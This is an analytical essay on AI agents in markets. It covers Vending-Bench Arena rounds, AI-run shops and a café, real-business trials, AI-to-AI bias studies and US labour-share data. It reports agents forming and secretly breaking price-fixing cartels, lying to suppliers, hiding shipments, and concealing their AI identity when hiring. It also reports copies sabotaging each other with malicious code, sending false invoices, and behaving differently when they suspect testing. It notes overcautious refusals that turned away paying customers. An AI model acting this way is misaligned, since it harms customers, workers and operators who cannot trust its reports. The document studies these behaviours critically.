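Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in June in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Andon Labs then compared the two Claude models over more runs in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Part of the difference may be that Fable 5 communicated more, since it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But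 a larger share of its emails was also about coordination.

In one run quoted by the company, Fable 5 early on ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later reasoned that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization". According to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, the model also openly refused to join a cartel while planning to match prices anyway.

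### Cartels that break down

In July, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The agents used human names and knew their rivals were AI models, but not which model was behind which name. They could also email a "management" address, but every complaint got the same noncommittal reply and never led to any intervention.

In TechCrunch's account, quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to Dmytro Syzov's (2026) Ukrainian version of the story for the news site InternetUA. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, reasoning that Sol had competed, not committed fraud. Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, and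 Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). These counts don't show which model was least reliable, since a model that makes more agreements has more to break. The Japanese site TechFeed reported that Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and hid this from it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3, the weaker model. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

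The first time a seller broke the cartel's agreement, customers saved one cent. Sol's price of $2.14 was still 43 percent above wholesale. Customers normally benefit when sellers break such agreements, but an unstable cartel can keep prices high for as long as its members undercut each other in small steps.

Opus 5 had an average balance of $11,182 in runs where it operated a machine alone, but TechRepublic gives this figure as its result in the competition. TechFeed reports that in the Arena, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

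Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports four games in which none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games.

| Arena round, 2026 | Competitors | Price-fixing | Final balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 took part, less often than earlier Claude models | Opus 4.8 behind both others |
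| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed it, Opus 4.8 sometimes accepted, GPT-5.5 never did | Fable 5 behind both others |
| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 took part in every game; Sol proposed a minimum price and undercut it | Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 |
| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 |

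These results give an operator little reason to prefer a model that colludes. Fable 5 proposed all the cartels in its round and came last. Sol profited from an agreement by breaking it, and its successor earned more without one, though against different rivals. This is mildly reassuring, because according to the argument for gradual disempowerment, competition will select whatever behaviour is profitable.

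There was less collusion, but all three models in the September round still deceived suppliers. In one of its solo runs, Opus 5.5 calculated prices about 21% below what it had really paid and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged them. In another, it claimed to be already paying a discounted price that its supplier had refused to give it, and the new supplier matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

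### Prompts, awareness of testing and small samples

Under Vending-Bench's instructions, only the agent's bank balance counts. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's part in testing Claude Mythos Preview, quotes harsher instructions from the Arena, which threaten the less profitable agents with shutdown. An agent that fixes prices under such instructions is doing roughly what they reward, so the results might reveal more about the instructions than about the agent.

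Instructions clearly matter, as one added reminder showed in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. In a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a plain instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model, according to TechRepublic. But instructions can't explain everything in the Arena, and training seems to make a large difference as well. GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel in a contest where Fable 5 proposed them, and Opus 5.5 refused to do what Opus 5 had done two months earlier.

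A real operator under pressure from rivals may also well write a prompt that rewards only profit, and might prefer not to ask how the agent meets its target. TechRepublic compares the management address that never intervened to companies whose staff can report a problem only to someone with no power to fix it. But the Arena mostly lacks the fines, lawsuits and angry customers that real businesses face. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar agreements. It also paid only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, after reasoning in one of them that there was no clear penalty for ignoring complaints. Sol paid $655. If that total also covers six runs, Opus 5 still lost despite spending about $108 less per run on refunds.

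The agents often realise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude, apparently to avoid a penalty in the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. According to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a talk by Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, it is therefore unclear whether a test shows how an agent would treat a real customer or only how it acts when it believes that nobody can get hurt.

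An agent that suspects it is being tested might misbehave because it thinks the victims are imaginary, or behave well because it thinks someone is watching. The second possibility applies to the clean result in September, and may also help explain why assessments of one model can disagree. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had reported unusually little deception from Opus 5 in its own audits only days before Andon Labs published the July results. Petersson argues that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from real operations. An agent that can't tell them apart might carry habits from one into the other.

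The samples are also tiny. The Arena results for June are based on five runs, those for July on six and those for September on four. Even the comparison of 9 cartels in 12 runs with 4 in 12 is weak, because a gap at least that large would turn up in about one comparison out of ten if both models were equally prone to form cartels. The fact that cartels appeared repeatedly across several Claude models is stronger evidence than any single score. It shows that capable agents will sometimes fix prices without being told to, but not how often they would do it in business.

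### How agents choose between offers

Agents also act as buyers, and their weaknesses can determine which sellers survive. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, negotiate and pay. The simulation uses invented customers and businesses so that the best possible outcome can be calculated and compared with the agents' choices. The best models came close to this outcome when given ideal search results, but did much worse as the number of options grew.

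The agents also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received. Speed gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did. A dishonest business could also get some models to send it money by planting instructions in its messages.

The preference for early offers could push people out of a market even if buyers' agents don't favour AI sellers. Suppose a family's agent writes to ten plumbing firms. A firm with an automated agent answers within a second and gets the job, while a plumber who is working on a repair doesn't answer until lunchtime. That plumber now has a reason to let an agent quote prices, even if the family would have been happy to wait. In this small case, the competitive pressure to delegate comes from a flaw in the buyer's agent that its developer could probably correct. The models in this test are more than a year old, so newer ones may have a weaker preference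 for early offers.

Delegating to AI agents can also shift money between people when some have stronger agents than others. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bargained on behalf of the company's staff over real possessions, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and many participants said they would pay for such a service. In a secret parallel test, Anthropic gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, and others Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with the stronger model got objectively better deals, and those with the weaker one did not notice their disadvantage.

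If this holds in larger markets, people who can afford better agents will gradually gain at the expense of those who can't, without anyone complaining. Both groups are human, so this is evidence about inequality among AI users rather than a shift of wealth to AI systems.

### A shared taste for AI writing

One group of experiments does seem to show AI systems favouring each other. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked language models to choose between two texts about the same thing, such as product descriptions or summaries of a scientific paper, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models mostly chose the product or paper whose text came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and did so more often than human judges. The paper, which Kulveit co-wrote, warns that AI agents could come to discriminate against humans in general.

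The AI descriptions might simply have been better, so the study used human judges to test this explanation. If people had preferred the AI texts just as strongly, there would be no sign of bias. The result therefore depends on how well a small number of judges represent human taste. Laurito and colleagues discussed the choice of judges and datasets again in a published reply to a critic.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses their data and undermines the idea of solidarity. It compares which model wrote each text with which model chose it. Some models write texts that every chooser likes, and some choosers like AI writing more than others do. A model that favoured its own writing would choose it even more often than these two tendencies predict, but the reanalysis found no detectable effect of this kind. The models seem to like a style common to their writing.

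Other research on the subject is mixed. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models which grade text can recognise their own output and tend to favour it. In the same year, Wataoka and colleagues attributed such preferences largely to familiarity, suggesting that a model gives higher marks to text it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models recommend AI-related options to people who ask for advice and overestimate the pay in AI jobs. This bias towards AI as a subject or a career doesn't show that an agent would rather do business with another AI system than with a person.

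AI agents that share a preference for AI-written text can cause economic harm even if they have no loyalty to other AIs. A craftsman who writes an honest description of a chair may lose sales to a rival who used a model to write one, if customers' agents read the descriptions. The craftsman can solve this by paying for an AI writer too, but then part of the income from each chair goes to that AI's operator.

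### Partners for as long as it pays

The agents in the July round knew that every rival was an AI model, yet they exploited each other as readily as they exploited customers, which doesn't look like loyalty. They made agreements when they expected to profit and broke them when undercutting paid more, much as human cartels do.

Copies of one model can turn on each other as well. Anthropic asked three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. They soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing the others' processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Some later worked out that they had received conflicting orders, apologised and agreed to a truce. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, while most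 runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Being identical therefore doesn't guarantee that copies will cooperate, which seems to depend on how the model handles conflict.

None of the Arena rounds included a human competitor, so they cannot show whether an agent would betray a person more readily than another AI system. A direct test would offer agents the same deals from partners randomly labelled as human or AI, and count the agreements broken under each label. Until someone finds a difference in such a test, the simplest explanation is that agents cooperate with whoever helps them reach the goal in their instructions.

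On this evidence, operators would gain most from AI cartels, since they receive the profits and can change the instructions or replace the model. But their control is incomplete, because an agent may fix prices without being told to and call it something harmless. An operator who checks only the bank balance might not learn of the price-fixing until a regulator does.

Agents that resemble each other can also act as a group without any agreement. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a shared system with limited capacity, they all chose to flood it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million jobs. In a repeated game where each agent could cooperate with the others or betray them, all the agents betrayed at the same moment and all lost. If thousands of shops used one model to set prices, they might all raise prices or start a price war at the same time, even though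 no operator had chosen either.

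## Trials in which AI agents run real businesses

AI agents have also run businesses with real money, staff and customers. Andon Labs, which also runs the simulated vending competition, ran most of these trials. The trials mainly concern delegation, because the agents decide what to sell, what to charge and whom to hire. They are also relevant to replacement, because an agent does a manager's job. They offer little evidence about ownership transfer or lock-in, because no agent kept its earnings and the operator could end any trial.

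### Project Vend

In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. AI Engineer says the trial lasted a month. According to IntuitionLabs, Claudius managed the stock, prices and orders, and lost money at first, partly because of a discount scheme. Anthropic reported that Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and quickly found two sellers of Dutch products when someone asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, but missed many chances to make money.

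Newer models did better. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' account, reports that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. This depended on customers being reasonably honest. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated another machine, which Andon Labs had helped set up, into giving away all its stock, and it went bankrupt (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). Andon Labs still decided that vending machines had become too easy and moved on to a shop.

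### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, an expensive district of San Francisco, and put an agent named Luna in charge (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received $100,000, a company card and internet access, and was told to make a profit. It designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural, and stocked books, candles, prints and games. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and telephone.

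The shop opened in April 2026. SFist (2026) reported that Luna had failed to schedule any staff for the first day. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit, and a reporter who visited in September found no customers.

It is hard to tell how much of this Luna did alone. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asked "the Board" for help when a tool broke or the strategy was unclear. An agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence, especially in a reply to people who had called the shop a stunt.

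Luna manages the shop with unusually wide powers, but Andon Labs holds the lease, provided the money and employs the staff. The shop's website nonetheless names Luna as the owner and calls the shop San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs also signed the lease for a café in Stockholm, which opened on 18 April 2026 and is managed by an agent named Mona. Mona runs on Google's Gemini and started with a budget of $21,000. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Human baristas make and serve the coffee, and take instructions from Mona on Slack.

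By mid-May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Some of that spending was the one-off cost of opening, but some was waste. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of workers. It also bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to a company post quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". On other days Mona ordered bread too late and sandwiches came off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take it into account.

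In September, technews reported that the shop and the café were both still losing money, with high rents and human wages to pay. Andon Labs said each new model had managed them better than the last, and expected both to become profitable eventually.

### Luna and Mona as employers

Luna advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna didn't mention that it was an AI when it judged that saying so would hurt its chances of hiring someone.

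In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but then lost track of it. It had given the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but had taken no contractual action. Stan reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

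Corbeels (2026), in *AI-Informed Dismissal*, treats the case as a gap in accountability, because humans shaped a decision that appeared to be the AI manager's. Luna, the AI manager, wrote the rule that the worker broke. It then recommended dismissal in answer to a pointed question from the people who went on to approve it. A worker who wanted to contest the decision could complain to Andon Labs, but might struggle to show whose judgement was at fault.

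Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. This is some evidence against the idea that AI managers will be harsher than humans, but Luna was lenient partly because it forgot its own rules, and forgetting can also hurt staff. One of Mona's baristas told the news agency AFP that the pay was good but that Mona messaged at all hours of the night, forgot holiday requests and regularly asked the barista to pay for purchases (AFP report carried in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*).

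Andon Labs protects these workers from the worst mistakes. It guarantees the shop staff's pay, and Hanna Petersson said the company would have stepped in if Mona had set a poor salary. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, to which it added "For now." An ordinary employer that adopts an AI manager to save money may not want to pay people to check its decisions.

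### Pion

In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the software behind its shop and café, to outside users through a waiting list. Pion gives an agent continuing access to email, a telephone, banking, a browser and a secure computer. Users can hand the agent an existing business or a new idea, which lets Andon Labs study many more kinds of business than it could run itself.

According to technews, the company wants to know when AI systems will be able to acquire real-world resources on their own. It hopes that well-supervised agents will make goods and services cheaper, but worries that a misaligned agent could spend its earnings on its own goals. It also accepts that large numbers of neglected businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first. A business whose owner has stopped paying attention would be closer to Critch's production web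 than the shop or the café is, because its agent would keep trading with nobody checking the results.

### Make Me a Million-Bench

In the largest of these trials, three leading models competed directly. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, reports the results of 15 businesses that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon invented and ran on Pion. Each model had five businesses, with $1,000 for each. Andon Labs supplied the money, so it bore the losses.

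The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours under conditions described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could create more agents to share the work. The agents were not allowed to approach strangers to find customers. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The rules also prohibited human help, though the model Neon completed some tasks itself that the other models passed to a person.

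All 15 businesses lost money. The table adds up the results for each model's five businesses.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Smallest and largest loss | $18 and $254 | $95 and $503 | $130 and $311 |
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Costs, excluding computing | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |

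Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all of them. Astra came first by doing almost that. It spent only about $65 on advertising for each business, refused to accept websites' terms of service on the businesses' behalf, and asked for human help 21 times. It also interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs commented that Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, a conclusion the company thought was based more on pessimism than on data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

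Fable 5.2 was the only model to make sales regularly. Most of its revenue came from same-day funeral programmes ($338) and energy-code reports that builders need for permits ($316). The funeral business had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses and also the largest loss. It spent about $840 to make two sales.

All 12 sales in the trial came through Google ads. Of the people who clicked on Fable's ads, 1.7 percent bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640. That would have nearly covered Fable's costs of $1,711, if the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil and computing was free.

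Neon's costs were nearly as high as Fable's, but it made only one sale. It was the most independent of the three and the least scrupulous. It twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Neon finished last, so cutting corners gave it no advantage in this trial.

### Why the businesses lost money

Three days is very little time to make a new business profitable. Many human founders would also have lost money, and no human founders competed under the same rules. The shop and the café had months, but they had to pay rent and wages in expensive cities.

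The restrictions probably prevented some sales, but they can't be the main explanation. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which that company gave each of seven models $300 and an unrestricted computer and told them to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours, and most of them chose to sleep most of the time. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. A ban on approaching strangers therefore prevents a good deal of abuse as well as some legitimate selling.

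The results of that trial also include the cost of computing, which Andon Labs left out of its own results. The seven agents together spent about $2,800 on computing (about $400 each) and $360 on everything else. If each business in the Million-Bench had also used about $400 of computing, Fable's average loss would have been about $600 instead of $203. The comparison is rough because the models and their tasks were different.

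Finding customers seems to be harder for AI agents than running the business once customers arrive. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model that sold nothing, turned $500 into an average of $15,515 in Andon Labs' solo vending simulation, where the machine already has a location and buyers. In an earlier Bottleneck Labs trial, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent made legitimate improvements to a phone app but gained five users after spending most of 24 hours looking for a way to reach new ones.

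Andon Labs has reasons to want attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. The company's recruitment page, *Andon Labs*, describes its business as building autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop". An amusing failure brings it publicity, and a success would help it sell Pion. But publicity should also have made the shop and café look more successful than they were. The shop appeared on the front page of the New York Times, and the café drew 50 to 80 curious customers a day in its first weeks. An ordinary business with an AI manager would not have had this attention, so the losses at the shop and café are stronger evidence of poor management than they first appear.

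These trials are much weaker evidence about the next few years. In late 2024, according to technews, models struggled to carry out several actions in a row, and one tried to contact the FBI because it thought someone had hacked its bank account. About a year later, the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit. Models still fall somewhat short in ordinary work too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two models and four others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

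For now, these results count against the claim that competition already forces firms to hand their management over to AI. A shop owner who replaced a competent manager with Luna would probably lose money, and Luna's shop survives because Andon Labs pays for it. The trials also show that the practical obstacles to putting an agent in charge are already small. Agents can open supplier accounts, hire staff, take payments and buy advertising, as long as a company provides its name and money. If an agent became reliably profitable, its operator could start hundreds of copies much faster than a human shopkeeper could open a second branch. However, copies in the same trade would soon bid against each other for advertising.

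## Data on jobs, wages and ownership

AI can displace workers long before it can run a business, because an employer whose staff use AI may need fewer of them. Official statistics, payroll records and company data show how far this has gone. They are relevant to replacement and the transfer of ownership, but contain nothing about lock-in and little about delegation, since statistical agencies record what people earn and own, not who made each decision. Most of the evidence is American because the United States has detailed data and the largest AI companies.

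### A fall that began before AI

In the third quarter of 2026, the US labour share was 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figure includes benefits as well as wages. It covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of national output, and leaves out government and non-profits. The Bureau first estimated 53.0 percent, and its revisions are often this large, so a change of a few tenths of a point means little.

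The long decline is much larger than that. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, puts the labour share at 65 percent in the early 1950s. Scheid (2026) reported for S&P Global that it averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 61.7 percent in the 1990s. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts it at 63.9 percent at the start of 2000, and it has fallen by about 11 percentage points since then. These businesses now produce roughly $25 trillion a year, so workers would receive about $2.8 trillion more a year if they still had their 2000 share of the same output.

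Most of the fall in the labour share came before modern AI. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, traces the decline. The share began to fall in the early 2000s, dropped sharply during the financial crisis and stabilised in the 2010s. After the pandemic it fell again, to 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level. The official figure at the time was 54.1 percent, which implies that the pre-pandemic level was about 56 percent. So roughly 8 of the 11 points were lost before the pandemic, which began nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

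Other causes must therefore explain most of the decline. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, lists weaker unions, earlier automation and the move of well-paid factory work to countries with lower wages. Economists also point to very large, profitable firms that need few workers for each dollar of sales, and to companies' growing ability to charge more than their costs.

AI might still explain part of the recent fall in workers' share of income, and Scheid partly credits it for higher productivity. To see whether the period since the pandemic was different, the New York Fed economists checked whether activity had moved towards industries that pay workers a small share of their income, or whether the workers' share had fallen within each industry. The whole decline between 2019 and 2024 came from within industries, as in the two previous downturns. They concluded that the recent fall resembles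 earlier ones.

This test cannot rule out AI, though. A bank that replaces its clerks with software also lowers the labour share within its own industry, so AI would produce the same pattern as the older causes. The economists also thought a longer expansion might raise the labour share again, as expansions usually did before 2000, but it has fallen further in the months since they wrote.

Inflation explains some of the latest drop. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, on the first estimates, hourly pay rose by 4.5 percent and output per hour by 2.1 percent, so the labour cost of each unit of output rose by 2.4 percent. *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, shows that the labour share fell by 1.6 percent, or about 0.9 of a percentage point, over the same year. For both to be true, businesses' prices must have risen by about 4 percent. If they had risen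 by only 2.4 percent, the labour share would have stayed level even with the same growth in productivity. The economist Jared Bernstein, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (2026), notes that inflation caused by war was outpacing wages.

### Why the measures disagree

Kulveit and colleagues expect the labour share of income to drift towards zero if AI displaces people, whereas in the past, they say, it stayed near 60 percent for about a century. Whether it did depends on how it is measured.

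| Measure | What workers' pay is divided by | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of nonfarm business | Output of businesses outside farming | 52.7% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Employee pay in gross domestic income | All income from production in the country | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Employee pay in national income | Income after deducting the wear on buildings and machines | 54.7% (second quarter of 2026) |

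The 49.6 percent figure comes from International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which projects that 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. That figure's denominator includes income that no worker or shareholder can spend, such as the money a company sets aside to replace worn-out machines. Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy group, calculated the 54.7 percent figure, as reported by Common Dreams. By that measure, the share was at least 60 percent for six decades before 2008. Unlike the other two, the business measure includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn for their own work.

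Kulveit and colleagues' figure is therefore a fair description of most of the twentieth century, but it does not reflect the decline since 2000. All three measures are at or near their lowest on record.

Part of that decline is an accounting effect. A surgeon who owns a clinic can take the same money for the same work as either salary or profit, and US tax changes in 1986 made profit more attractive for many such owners. They reorganised their companies so that the profits went straight onto their personal tax returns. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, estimate that this shift from salary to profit accounts for a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017. The other two thirds remain after this correction.

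Workers' share of income has fallen while their average pay has risen slightly. Bernstein quotes a calculation that hourly wages rose by 3 percent after inflation between the end of 2019 and mid-2026, while profits rose by 50 percent. This resembles the early stage of relative disempowerment. However, large raises for highly paid staff can lift average pay even when other workers' pay falls.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

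National totals cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes in the economy, so researchers compare jobs that AI could do with jobs it could not. The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow employment by age and occupation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

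The 13 percent decline is relative to the change in the least exposed jobs. If the number of young people in those jobs had grown by 5 percent, the number in the most exposed jobs would have fallen by about 9 percent.

The main rival explanation is that many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen dealt with much of this by comparing different jobs within the same company, so a company that reduced hiring in every department would not affect the result. The comparison does not rule out cuts aimed specifically at junior programmers, for example because companies had hired far too many of them in 2021 or had moved their work abroad.

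Research on companies that adopt AI is more encouraging. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2025 that French firms adopting AI tended to increase their total employment, even in occupations that other researchers had classed as likely to lose jobs. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, cite both this study and the one on young workers as evidence that the research is mixed. However, growing firms may simply be more likely to buy new technology. A firm that uses AI well can also take customers from a rival, which then lays people off, so employment could rise at every firm that adopts AI while falling across the industry.

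*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a Danish study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who used chatbots with those who did not, before and after chatbots arrived, and also used differences in employers' policies. They ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than about 1 percent. But a survey of people who already have jobs is poorly suited to finding people who were never hired, and the last survey took place in 2024, before companies had capable AI agents.

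Luduvice and Pinheiro, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used national data to estimate how easily AI hardware, treated as a separate kind of capital, can replace skilled workers together with their equipment. They found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.89. Because this is below one, more AI makes skilled workers and their equipment more valuable across the whole economy. But the estimate is only slightly below one, and it is a poor guide to an economy full of AI agents because the data end in 2024, when AI still had a weight of only about 2.4 percent in production.

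These results can all be correct. Employers may keep their experienced staff, let AI do the tasks they used to give beginners, and hire fewer beginners. Firms that adopt AI could grow at the same time, and workers who already have jobs would see little change in their pay. This would also fit the fall in weekly US claims for unemployment benefit, which reached a multi-decade low in late 2026, according to headlines in International Business Times. Claims count people who lose jobs, and a graduate who has not found a first job usually cannot claim.

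The payroll study is the best evidence so far that AI is replacing workers, and its finding concerns a small group at the start of their careers. If the effect is real, it illustrates the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a firm that hires no junior engineers today will have fewer senior ones to supervise its AI systems in ten years. The employment data do not yet show whether the gap closes when these workers move into other occupations.

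### More code, little more software

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output should grow much faster than working hours. Programming is the obvious place to check for this, since AI writes code well and companies record every change to it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later had to undo did not rise. This is strong evidence that developers can produce far more changes without an obvious loss of quality, but weaker evidence that they produced twice as much value, because developers told to double their output can split the same work into smaller changes.

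Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra code may improve existing products without leading to a new release. But the pattern suggests that writing code was only one of several limits on producing software, and that people still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find someone who wants it. For now, programming resembles the stage in the economic models at which AI does some essential tasks and human work remains scarce in the others.

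Productivity growth across the US economy has improved but is not exceptional. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Total hours worked have grown by 0.4 percent a year since late 2019, so AI has not reduced the overall amount of paid work, although hours were flat in the latest quarter.

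It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from AI. Hiring Lab calculates that companies' investment in software grew 11.1 percent a year between 2019 and 2024, and much of that was ordinary software. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

So far, AI has added to the economy mainly through companies' spending on it. Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. In an economy of about $33 trillion, that is roughly $100 billion or $200 billion. Output has risen by less than companies have spent because most of the money goes on imported equipment. Construction employs builders and electricians while it lasts. The spending reflects how much investors expect from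 AI, but it is not evidence of whether AI will replace workers.

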